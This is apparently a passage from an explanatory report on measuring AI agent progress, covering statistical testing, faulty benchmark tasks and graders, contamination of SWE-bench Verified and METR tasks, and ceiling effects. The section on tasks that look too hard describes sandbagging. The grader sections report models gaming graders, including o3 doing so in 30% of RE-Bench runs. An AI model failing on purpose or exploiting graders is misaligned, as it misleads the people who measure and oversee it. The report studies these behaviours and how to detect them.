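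Runs of the same model on the same task tend to agree because the model's pass rate on most tasks, whatever their length, is probably close to 0% or 100%, not because one run influences the next. Six runs on such a task give the evaluator little more information than one or two. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model therefore gives each run less weight when there are many runs of the same model on the same task.

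In eight runs on each of 128 tasks, the unchanged version of Nguyen's coding agent never solved 83 and always solved 10, so all the variation between runs came from the other 35. Its total score differed by only 1.2 percentage points between two sessions of four runs per task. A score this repeatable can still be a poor predictor of the agent's performance on other tasks.

Evaluators can save runs by repeating only the tasks whose results vary most. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, ran the 23 most variable of 42 tasks on four layouts each and the other 19 on one. It then averaged within each task so that the repeated ones didn't count for more. These 111 runs gave a steadier overall score than running every task three times, which takes 126 runs. The choice of which tasks to repeat goes out of date as agents improve, like other selections based on past results.

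Some kinds of failure recur much more often than others. In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of data analysis tasks, 52% of the data science mistakes that occurred at least once occurred in all three runs, compared with 36% of reasoning mistakes and 8% of tool or runtime failures. An evaluator who builds a test of tool use from the tool failures in a single run will therefore mostly collect failures that happened by chance, and the next version of the agent will seem better at using tools even if it isn't.

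### Related tasks

McNemar's test treats the result on each task as independent, but results on related tasks often are not. If all six gains in the earlier example came from two fixes, one in each of two code repositories, the evidence is more like two coin tosses than six, and the p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.5.

Evaluators can allow for this by adding up the gains within each family of related tasks and testing the families instead. Nguyen and Fithian calculate their confidence intervals this way, using METR's task families. The correction can change the conclusion. In Schröder's third round of training, all four versions made significant gains on the original exam when each of the 889 programs counted separately. When Schröder grouped the programs by the 25 templates that had produced them, only one gain was clearly above zero.

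In one of Nguyen's experiments, a changed coding agent passed 118 of 512 runs and the original passed 97. The difference is 2.9 times the standard deviation expected from random variation between runs, so the agents very probably differ on the experiment's 128 tasks. But most of the net gain came from 27 tasks in three of the 19 repositories. A test that grouped tasks by repository gave a p-value of 0.04, above the 0.025 limit Nguyen had set in advance, so Nguyen didn't claim an improvement.

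### Many skills and many versions

An evaluator who tests 20 sub-skills separately, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing has improved and the tests are independent. Holm's correction keeps that chance at or below 5% by requiring the smallest of the 20 p-values to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. To meet the first threshold, the new version has to gain ten tasks in a sub-skill without losing any, whereas six would be enough without the correction.

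The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient than Holm's. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the claimed improvements, and *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) uses it for many pairwise comparisons between models. It works well for finding skills to investigate further, but Holm's correction is better for a public claim about one skill.

Either correction has to cover every test the evaluator looked at, including those left out of the report. To do this, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* records beforehand, in writing, which 28 of its 40 main comparisons are planned, then applies Holm's correction once to those 28 and again to all 40.

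Choosing the best of several versions also exaggerates its gain. In each of three attempts to improve the coding agent, Nguyen compared several variants with the original on 48 tasks, then tested the highest-scoring variant once on new tasks.

| Variants compared | Leader's advantage on the 48 tasks | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +6.2 points | −0.35 points |
| 2 | +1.0 points | −0.39 points |
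| 2 | +5.2 points | +4.10 points |

Nguyen estimates that if five variants were as good as the original, the top scorer would still beat it by 2.4 points on average. A small comparison like this can identify broken variants, but it can't show how much better the top scorer is.

### A protocol for claiming an improvement

An evaluator who wants to claim that an agent has improved at a named skill can follow these steps:

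1. Before testing the new version, write down the skill, the tasks that require it, the statistical test, and the smallest gain that would matter. Include controlled variants of the tasks that don't require the skill.
2. Choose the tasks using runs that won't count toward the result, and don't rely only on the old version's failures.
3. Freeze both versions and run them afresh on the same tasks, with the same scaffold and budget. Alternate between them so that a slow server affects both.
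4. Report how many tasks the new version gained and lost, and test the difference by task family.
5. Check that the gain is larger on the tasks that require the skill than on the variants that don't.
6. Correct for every skill and version tested.
7. Repeat the comparison on new tasks from other families before claiming that the skill has improved in general.

*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026), a study of agents that operate Android phones, follows much of steps 3 and 4. It tests a frozen version of its agent using only fresh runs, and reports which tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. It compares versions on the same tasks with the same random seeds.

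If the gain doesn't pass the test, the evaluator should call it unconfirmed and say how large a gain the test could have detected. Nguyen calculated beforehand that the third test on new tasks had only about a 50% chance of detecting a gain of the required size, so the failure to detect one was weak evidence that the change didn't work.

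## Faulty tasks and graders

Fresh runs and a proper statistical test can show that an agent's results have changed, but not that the grader scored them correctly. Errors matter most on the tasks that agents fail, because broken tasks are concentrated there.

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks are broken and impossible to pass, and an agent passes 85% of the sound ones. Out of 100 tasks, it fails the 5 broken ones and about 14 of the 95 sound ones, so about a quarter of the unsolved tasks are broken. That share grows as the agent improves and solves more of the sound tasks.

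| Pass rate on sound tasks | Sound tasks unsolved | Broken tasks unsolved | Broken share of unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5 | 5 | 10% |
| 85% | 14.3 | 5 | 26% |
| 95% | 4.8 | 5 | 51% |
| 99% | 1.0 | 5 | 84% |

An evaluator who looks for tasks just beyond the best agent's ability by collecting its failures will also collect many broken tasks. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59% of the often-failed tasks OpenAI audited had tests that reject correct solutions.

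*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) reports faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, although people and language models had reviewed the tasks before release. Nineteen of the 28 were hard. Thirteen had pass rates of 15% or less, including three that no agent in the study had passed. After repairs, five of the thirteen had pass rates above 50%, but six stayed below 20%, so a task can be both faulty and hard. Agents passed each of the three previously unsolved tasks at least occasionally. The repaired version, 2.1, has no unsolved tasks, according to its release note (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

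Other agent benchmarks have similar problems. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) presents a checklist based on 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of errors. The paper applies the checklist to ten benchmarks and uses experiments to measure the problems. Seven of the ten had flawed tasks, and seven had flawed grading.

### Tasks that look too hard

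A task has false difficulty when agents fail it for reasons unrelated to the skill it is supposed to test. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the most common cause was a mismatch between the instructions and the grader, which affected 16 of the 28 faulty tasks. One grader required the agent to leave every byte of a database file unchanged, but this rule wasn't in the instructions. Other graders rejected valid solutions.

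Twelve of the tasks broke because software packages, websites or other outside resources changed. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks. The broken tasks lowered a leading open-source agent's score on the Chrome section by 28 percentage points.

Time limits can also make a task look too hard. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of all failed runs ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold. Most of that gap disappeared when runs could last up to 32 times as long, so Terminus-2 had mostly been slower rather than less capable. A tight limit makes sense for measuring speed, but in other evaluations it will make a new version that is only faster seem more capable. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours,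 which leading models rarely use up.

A task can look harder than it is because the agent refuses it on safety grounds or fails it deliberately. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped two tasks because of refusals. Evaluators should count refusals separately from other failures. Researchers call deliberate failure sandbagging, and an agent might do it, for example, if it infers that a high score would lead to restrictions. An agent that fails easy tasks but passes harder ones that need the same skill may be sandbagging.

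If the same tasks are impossible for both versions of an agent, the measured gain shrinks only slightly. With 5% of tasks broken, a 20-point gain on the sound tasks appears as 19 points. The loss is larger in a reserve of hard tasks, where the share of broken tasks is likely to be higher. In the earlier example of a 20-task reserve, a gain of three units had about a 94% chance of producing three or more passes. That chance falls to 81% if a quarter of the tasks are impossible, and to 53% if half are.

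Faults that affect the two versions differently do more harm. A stronger agent is more likely to find a correct solution that the task's author didn't think of, and a strict grader gives it no credit. Repairs to Terminal-Bench raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 with the Claude Code scaffold by 12.1 points and lowered those of the two weakest agents. The faults had made the difference between strong and weak agents look smaller, although repairing them hardly changed the ranking of all 19 agents.

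An agent's score can also rise without any gain in skill if an obstacle is removed between two tests. If the provider relaxes a safety filter, an agent may pass a task it used to refuse. Similarly, an evaluator who tested Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Opus 4.6's successor on Terminal-Bench 2.1 could mistake a 12-point gain from repairs to the benchmark for progress.

### Checking recorded failures

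In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues estimated how often graders wrongly record a failure. In July 2026, they took 150 recorded failures by agents that operate websites and desktop software. Two language models judged every run from its actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs, including every run the models disagreed on.

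| Benchmark | Failures checked | Correct work rejected | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **150** | **16** | **7** |

In all, 15.3% of the recorded failures were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 22%. One task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. On some AssistantBench tasks, search engines had stopped working or required proof that the user was human.

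The judges often disagreed. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, different judges called between 8% and 20% of the failures wrong. Most of these runs were difficult cases, so the judges probably agree more on ordinary runs. The audit included no recorded passes, so it doesn't measure how often graders accept bad work. A larger share of stronger agents' failures is probably wrong, because these agents pass more of the sound tasks.

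### Tasks that look too easy

A task has false ease when an agent can pass it without the skill it is meant to test. In an extreme case, Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The do-nothing agent could pass because some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a nonrefundable ticket, and the grader checked only that the database hadn't changed.

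Weak tests are a less obvious problem. For each task, SWE-bench Verified uses tests that developers wrote to check one particular fix, so the tests may miss mistakes in other fixes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to strengthen these tests. The model first wrote tests for relevant code that the existing ones didn't reach. It then wrote plausible but wrong fixes that still passed, and added tests to catch them.

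The researchers used stronger tests to regrade 11,041 fixes that had passed the original tests. The fixes came from 30 leading agents, and 2,184 of the fixes, or about 20%, failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

Strengthening tests can make a task unfairly hard. The researchers found that 53 of the 500 new test sets required details specific to the reference solution, and they corrected those sets. Without any new tests for those 53 tasks, the method still rejects about 15% of the fixes. Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. For example, 25 fixes failed because they didn't convert a numeric password to text, but the paper's summary of the request doesn't mention numeric passwords.

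Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from the more difficult SWE-bench Pro, stronger tests lowered scores by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

Weak tests can hide real progress. If an old version of an agent already passes with an incomplete fix, a new version gets no extra credit for a complete one. They can also produce a false gain if the new version writes more fixes that are wrong but pass.

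Agents can also game a grader, passing by exploiting how it checks the work. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass terminal tasks without solving them as intended. The researchers made over 40,000 runs on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, examined the likely cases of gaming more closely, and confirmed that 331 tasks (18%) could be gamed. The rate ranged from 13% to 24% across the benchmarks.

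Two later papers give different counts. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%), and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports 409 of 1,860 (22%). All three papers report 3,632 successful gaming runs, so they are probably counting the results of one audit in different ways.

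These figures show how many tasks a model can game when told to. They don't show how often agents do so in ordinary tests, though it does happen. Zhong and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 gamed the grader in 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks.

Gaming can make a reserve of hard tasks falsely indicate progress. If 16% of tasks can be gamed, a reserve of 20 will contain about three of them. A new version of an agent that starts gaming graders could then pass those three, enough to suggest a large gain, without being any better at the work.

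Zhong and colleagues propose using three agents to strengthen graders. One tries to game the grader, another repairs it, and a third solves the task honestly to check that the repaired grader still accepts good work. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, this method reduced a stronger model's success rate at gaming the graders from 39% to 17%.

### Should the environment be difficult?

Bercovich (2026), who has reviewed tasks for Terminal-Bench, writes in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* that a common mistake is to write a task like a prompt. People who write prompts want the model to succeed, so they add steps, reminders and emphasis. Bercovich recommends that a task state its goal once, clearly, and leave the method to the agent, because each extra sentence can conflict with the tests.

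Tests should check results, not methods. If a task requires the agent to let only certain users perform certain operations, the test should try those operations, because the agent's settings may differ from the task author's and still work. Bercovich also warns against "clerical" difficulty, such as failing an agent for putting a dollar sign in a field meant for a plain number.

Bercovich mainly argues that "real difficulty is conceptual rather than environmental." A good task tests whether the agent can find an approach, investigate and recover from mistakes. Limiting memory, shortening the time limit or adding more of the same work makes a task harder without making it better.

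Some good tasks seem to contradict this. In Bercovich's favorite, the agent must install Windows XP on a virtual machine inside a container. It has to choose dozens of settings in advance, and if it misses one, the installer stops and waits for a person. The goal is simple, and most of the difficulty comes from the environment. Terminal-Bench's call for new tasks also recommends making tasks challenging through richer environments, with many services, file systems and databases.

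The claim works better as a rule about which obstacles are fair. An obstacle is fair if a capable person with the same access could find and overcome it, and if every agent faces it. A misconfigured server is fair because the agent can read its logs. A memory limit that the agent can't detect is unfair, and so is a website that blocks some runs but not others. Bercovich counts debugging as conceptual difficulty, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

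To keep a test fair in a messy environment, Dong and colleagues suggest using software to add network delays and interface changes from a fixed random seed, so that every agent meets the same ones. An evaluator can then use a controlled variant without these disruptions to check whether a new version of an agent has only become better at handling them. Such an improvement would count as progress in a test of system administration, but not in one of algorithm design.

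### Checks for a new task

These five checks find different faults, and the cheaper ones don't replace the others:

1. Run a reference solution and confirm that it passes.
2. Ask someone who didn't write the task to solve it from the instructions alone.
3. Run an agent that does nothing and confirm that it fails.
4. Read the transcript of every first pass.
5. Review tasks that weak agents pass and strong ones fail.

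A reference solution shows that a task is possible, but perhaps only for someone who already knows the answer. Bercovich therefore wants the solution to include the commands that would reveal the problem, not just the fix. Evaluators should also rerun the solution regularly. Outside changes broke twelve Terminal-Bench tasks, and the reference solutions failed on all twelve, so rerunning them would have caught the problem. Buchanan and colleagues set time and memory limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and grader need.

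Someone who attempts a task independently can notice missing information that its author takes for granted. For a verified subset of the tasks in *TerminalWorld* (2026), annotators carried out each reference solution step by step and repaired the environment where necessary. This confirms that the solution works, but someone following it can't easily judge whether the task's instructions are sufficient on their own. Independent attempts are expensive for long tasks. They are most valuable for the reserve, because no agent has shown that those tasks are fair by passing them.

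Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for people who write terminal tasks, requires both the reference solution and the do-nothing check. The do-nothing check would have exposed the problem in τ-bench. If the right response is to refuse a request, the grader should require the agent to state the refusal. Terminal-Bench 3.0 also tests each task with an agent that tries to cheat, and runs the grader in a different container from the agent.

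A first pass on a hard task may be an early sign of progress, or it may come from a fault in the task or grader. A language model can help reviewers decide which transcripts to read first. In *Terminal Wrench*, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of gamed runs and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones. At those rates, if 10 of 100 first passes were gamed, it would flag about eight of them and four or five honest ones. It caught only 44% when the agents' own commentary was removed, so evaluators should keep full transcripts.

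Reviewers should read some failed runs as well as passing ones, because correct work that the grader rejected appears only among the failures. Bercovich suggests running an agent five times and looking for what the failures have in common. GPT-5, for example, tended to open a text editor that it then couldn't operate.

The last check needs results from several agents. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) flags questions that models with low overall scores are more likely to answer correctly, along with questions that show related warning signs. This pattern is a warning sign because, if the Rasch model holds, stronger models should do better on every question. On nine language-model benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions.

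A single reversal, in which a weak agent passes a task that a strong agent fails, is little evidence that the task is faulty. If the weak agent passes a sound task 30% of the time and the strong one passes it 70% of the time, a reversal will occur in 9% of single-run comparisons. Evaluators should therefore repeat the runs before inspecting the task. Even if the reversal persists, the strong agent may be refusing the task, or the weak agent may be better at the skill it tests. Comparing agents this way can't reveal faults in tasks that no agent passes.

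When the instructions and the grader conflict, the builder can change either. Buchanan and colleagues usually changed the grader to accept any correct solution, because adding the grader's requirements to the instructions can give away part of the answer. After a repair, the evaluator needs to estimate the task's difficulty again, since the task may no longer belong in the reserve. To update earlier results, Terminal-Bench 4.0 requires rerunning the agents if the repair changes the instructions, environment or resources, but only regrading their saved work if it changes the grader alone.

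## Contamination: when the agent has met the task before

An agent can also pass a sound, fairly graded task because it already knows the answer. Contamination means that the model has been exposed to the task, its solution or close copies, either in training or during the test. This often happens by accident, because developers train models on much of the public internet and benchmark builders take many of their tasks from it.

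### How answers reach the agent

Contamination occurs most directly when the training data contains the task or its solution. A new model usually has a later training cutoff (the date when its training data ends) than the one it replaces, so it may have been trained on solutions published between the two dates. The evaluator could then mistake the resulting rise in score for an improvement in capability.

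Close copies in the training data have a similar effect. A developer may filter out a benchmark's own files but miss a translation, a duplicate of the code repository, or the same puzzle with different numbers.

The agent may also find the answer during the run. A coding agent could search the web for the bug report, or read the official fix in the repository's later history if the builder left it there. More capable agents are better at searching, so a new version may look up more answers than the old one did. If its score rises as a result, an evaluator could mistake an improvement in searching for one in programming.

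Developers can also train a model on a benchmark's known topics without copying any of its tasks. This isn't strictly contamination, and the agent does get better at those topics, but its score misleads evaluators who treat the benchmark as a sample of much broader work.

Remembered answers raise the pass rate most on tasks the agent would otherwise fail. If an agent remembers the solutions to a share *m* of the tasks and passes the others at rate *p*, its overall pass rate is *p* + *m*(1 − *p*). The table uses *m* = 10%.

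| Pass rate without memory | Pass rate with memory | False gain |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.5% | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| 2% | 11.8% | 9.8 points |

A reserve of hard tasks is especially vulnerable to contamination. In the earlier example of a 20-task reserve, an unimproved agent passes each task 1.8% of the time and has about a 0.5% chance of passing three or more. If it also has a 10% chance of remembering each solution, its chance of passing three or more rises to about 42%.

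### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench, from 2023, took bug reports and fixes from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and its repair must pass hidden tests from the project. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them.

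By February 2026, the record on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found 82 of the tasks (59%) to be faulty. In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation that the task description didn't ask for. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

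The flaws increased the advantage a model gained from contamination, because a model that could recall the original fix could use it to meet the hidden tests' requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't explicitly specified in the bug report. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the software it was repairing, had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

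Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the record score had risen in six months. Contamination may explain only part of that rise, because older models may have known some of the same answers and a model can sometimes guess a missing name.

OpenAI then checked whether models from other companies had seen the tasks too. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, fix and tests, then had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns to draw out details. One language model judged how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. OpenAI published examples but no rates, so the evidence doesn't show how many points contamination added to any model's score.

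The examples also differ in strength as evidence of contamination. Given a short hint about a missing username, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the fix deleted those lines, so any agent attempting the task could already read them in the repository.

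OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The page repeats Epoch's earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors, but the 82 that OpenAI identified make up 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI examined only the tasks that o3 often failed. Epoch's reviewers Brand and Denain had already rated the benchmark's contamination risk high. In October 2026, Epoch launched a project to audit benchmarks more widely (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

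If the 82 flawed tasks had been impossible without inside knowledge, an agent without that knowledge could have scored at most 83.6%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least about 50 of them. It may have remembered some fixes and guessed what the tests required on others. Some of the tasks may also have been easier to solve than the audit suggested. We can't tell from the score alone which of these explanations is right.

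Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how much unstated details matter on SWE-Milestone, another coding benchmark. In 35 published runs, sections of code whose tests depended on an unstated name or path that the agent couldn't infer failed 80.6% of the time, compared with 48.4% for similar sections without such a dependency. Removing the affected tests hardly changed the ranking of agents, but these tests favored agents that reproduced the original project's names. Those agents may have memorized the names or be good at guessing a project's conventions.

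Ding also checked four other benchmarks. At least a third of tasks had this problem in benchmarks whose builders used release notes or model-written summaries as instructions, but almost none did in those whose builders screened the tasks or wrote them to match the tests. Matching instructions to tests therefore makes grading fairer and reduces how much an agent can gain from memory.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its probe had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. Five months later, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

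### METR's 14 tasks

Training on a benchmark's topics is harder to detect than a memorized fix. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, argues that METR's time horizons were easy to influence this way. During 2025, the leading models' horizons rose from about one hour to four, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Most tasks in that range were machine learning projects or cybersecurity contests in which players break into practice systems, and METR had published short descriptions of the pool they came from.

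A developer could write similar tasks or buy them from a data vendor, then train on them. The post doesn't accuse anyone of doing this to raise a METR score, but it points out that developers had other reasons to train on these topics, which OpenAI had openly targeted for its coding models. The chart may therefore have shown progress mainly in the areas where developers were trying hardest.

The post also shows how much a few tasks can matter. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes, although the model passed about 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours. It failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, which pulled the fitted curve down. Most of these were cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training on such material for safety reasons, but offers no direct evidence.

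Fourteen tasks spread evenly between one and four hours amount to seven per doubling of human time. If the slope of METR's curve stays fixed, a rough calculation suggests that each additional task passed lengthens the horizon by about a seventh of a doubling, or 10%, and that seven additional tasks double it. One or two lucky passes would therefore lengthen the horizon only modestly, but training that helped with most of the cybersecurity contests could have a large effect.

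METR employees replied in the comments, speaking for themselves. One disputed a separate claim in the post, that the exponential trend was largely a product of the logistic curve METR fits to its results. Other curves also produced an exponential trend, and the post's author largely accepted this. But a researcher who co-wrote METR's original paper agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people overrate or misread time horizons. Another commenter defended the overall trend by pointing to six years of earlier results. Those results support the claim of long-run growth, but they provide little evidence about the exact pace in 2025, when developers were training heavily on tasks like METR's.

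### Detecting contamination

Evaluators can compare an agent's results on tasks published before and after its model's training cutoff. Suppose the old agent's cutoff comes before all the tasks, while the new agent's cutoff falls between the first 100 and the last 100. The new agent gains 20 points on the earlier tasks but only 8 on the later ones. Exposure to the earlier tasks in training could explain the 12-point difference. However, with one run per task and pass rates near 50%, the standard error of that difference is about 10 points if the results are independent. Halving it would take about 400 tasks in each group.

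Comparing an agent's scores on tasks published before and after its model's training cutoff can mislead if the later tasks are of a different kind, or if the developer added newer data after the stated cutoff. The comparison also can't detect training on a benchmark's topics, because that raises scores on both groups of tasks.

Another method is to change the task and see whether the pass rate falls. Rewording the bug report catches a model that recognizes the text, but a model that remembers Django's fix can still use it. A stronger test changes the answer, for example by renaming the `edit_only` parameter in the tests and stating the new name in the instructions, so that a model that copies the old fix would fail. Before agents were common, researchers used a similar method on school mathematics questions, changing the names and numbers in well-known problems.

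A lower pass rate on a regenerated task is evidence of memorization only if the new version is as hard as the original. An older agent that has seen neither version can help check this. Regenerated tasks also don't detect a model that has learned the template, because it can solve every new instance the same way.

Builders can put a marker string, a long random code, in every file of a benchmark. Developers can then search their training data for the code and remove the files that contain it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it was probably trained on a file that contained it. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly by marker strings and password-protecting published tasks. But markers don't help when the answer was public before the benchmark existed. The fixes in SWE-bench, for example, came from open-source projects whose files carried no marker. People may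 also copy a task without its marker, and a model may learn the marker from a web page that doesn't include the task.

Asking a model for a task's hidden details, as OpenAI did, can provide direct evidence of exposure. Evaluators should also ask similar questions about tasks published after the training cutoff, to measure how often the model guesses correctly. Failure to recite an answer is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen it, because a model may still use material it can't quote on request.

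Exposure also doesn't always help. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* presents 50 tasks in which an agent must rebuild a program that it can run but not read. Some of the original source code was probably in models' training data. Vetto argues that a model may still be unable to connect a program's observed behavior to its code, just as a model that has learned a fact in one direction may fail to recall it in the other. This is plausible, but it needs testing for each new model, since a stronger one may make the connection.

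### What the defenses cost

Keeping tasks private is the most obvious defense. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and scaffold on code licensed from real businesses. The best, Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Code, passed 38.8% of its runs. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, and each combination attempted each task eight times. As an estimate of Fable's pass rate on similar tasks, that score would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points if Fable were equally likely to pass every task, and about 15 if it always passed some tasks and always failed the rest.

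Outsiders also can't check the graders of private tasks. OpenAI and independent researchers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified because the tasks were public. Similarly, METR's task descriptions could have helped a developer choose training material, but they also let a critic count the 14 tasks. Private tasks can leak as well, because an evaluator who tests a commercial model usually has to send them to the company that runs it.

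Delayed release is a compromise. The builder keeps tasks private while they are in use, then retires them and publishes them with the agents' transcripts. Outsiders can then check the old results, although customers and regulators may already have acted on them.

A builder who can generate new versions of a task can publish the old ones and test agents on the new ones. If the builder also publishes the generator, outsiders can check it for errors, but agent developers can use it to produce unlimited practice material. Keeping the generator private prevents this, but then nobody else can check whether the new versions are correct and as hard as the old ones.

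Of the defenses against contamination, an offline environment limits outside scrutiny the least, because the builder can publish all of it. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and deletes any repository history dated after the original bug report, so agents can't look up the official fix. Of the 500 tasks, it leaves out 16 that don't run reliably on its systems, in some cases because their tests need a network. A model working offline can still reproduce an answer from its training data, and an offline test can't measure work that requires online research.

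*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, leak checks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. A private benchmark could publish much of this without releasing its tasks, but readers would have to trust the auditor.

### Good measuring tasks are good training tasks

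Contamination is a particular problem near the capability boundary because the best tasks for measuring an agent are also among the best for training it. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, a grader scores the runs, and the training software makes the better runs more likely. The model can learn from a task this way only if some runs pass and others fail, because otherwise there are no better runs to reinforce.

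| Pass rate | Information in one run | Chance that eight runs include both a pass and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 57% |
| 30% | 0.21 | 94% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 57% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 8% |

*Information is for a discrimination of 1.*

Both columns peak at 50%. The information formula contains *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the variance of a pass-or-fail reward. A developer and an evaluator searching the same pool for useful tasks will therefore tend to choose the same ones.

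Partial credit extends the problem to harder tasks. The ProgramBench tasks have many separate checks, so a run can earn part of the reward without passing. This is why Vetto promotes such tasks for reinforcement learning. Milestones that help an evaluator tell failed runs apart can also help a developer train on them.

Even without misusing a benchmark, developers can train agents on similar tasks by commissioning their own at the same difficulty and on the same topics, and vendors have a strong incentive to supply them. Evaluators can't prevent this, but they can measure some of its effects. One way is to build twice as many tasks as needed, publish a random half and keep the rest private. If the next agent gains 25 points on the public half and 15 on the private half, about 10 points probably come from exposure to the published tasks. The other 15 carry over to new tasks from the same source,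 but they may not carry over to other kinds of work.

### Memorized answers and narrow skills

An evaluator can find out how far an improvement extends by testing the old and new agents on tasks increasingly different from the original ones. The gains in this table are invented.

| Tasks | Memorized answers | Learned template | Narrow skill | Broad skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | +20 | +20 | +20 | +20 |
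| Regenerated instances | +1 | +19 | +20 | +20 |
| New tasks on the same topic | 0 | +3 | +17 | +19 |
| New topics needing the same skill | 0 | 0 | +2 | +16 |

*Gains in percentage points.*

For METR's cybersecurity tasks, the third row would contain newly written contests, and the fourth might involve tracing an unfamiliar fault in ordinary business software. An agent trained heavily on contests would probably improve on the new ones. If it didn't also improve at tracing the fault, its gain on contests would be real, but it would be weak evidence that the agent could now do longer software tasks in general. Each row needs enough tasks for a fair comparison, and 14 in total would be far too few.

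Whether a narrow gain matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company choosing a general programming assistant should discount a gain that appears only in security contests. Someone assessing the risk of cyberattacks shouldn't, because an agent that learned to break into systems through targeted training can still break into them. Even memorized answers can matter to someone assessing that risk. An agent that recalls a published attack hasn't shown that it can discover a new one, but the attack may still work on unpatched systems.

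## Ceiling effects, floor effects and the renewal of task sets

Even a sound task that no agent has seen before stops being useful once agents reliably pass it. A ceiling effect is the loss of measurement when agents score near the maximum, and a floor effect is the same loss near zero. Suppose every task in a set has a difficulty of 0 on the Rasch scale. An agent's expected score rises by 23 percentage points when its ability improves from 0 to 1, but by only about 3 when its ability improves from 3 to 4 or from −4 to −3.

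The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100%. If 5% of the tasks are impossible, a perfect agent scores 95%. An evaluator who waits for scores of 100% before building new tasks will wait too long.

### Measuring saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores can't reliably distinguish the top models and those models score near the maximum it seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. A stagnated benchmark may become useful again when a new kind of model solves tasks that no earlier model could solve.

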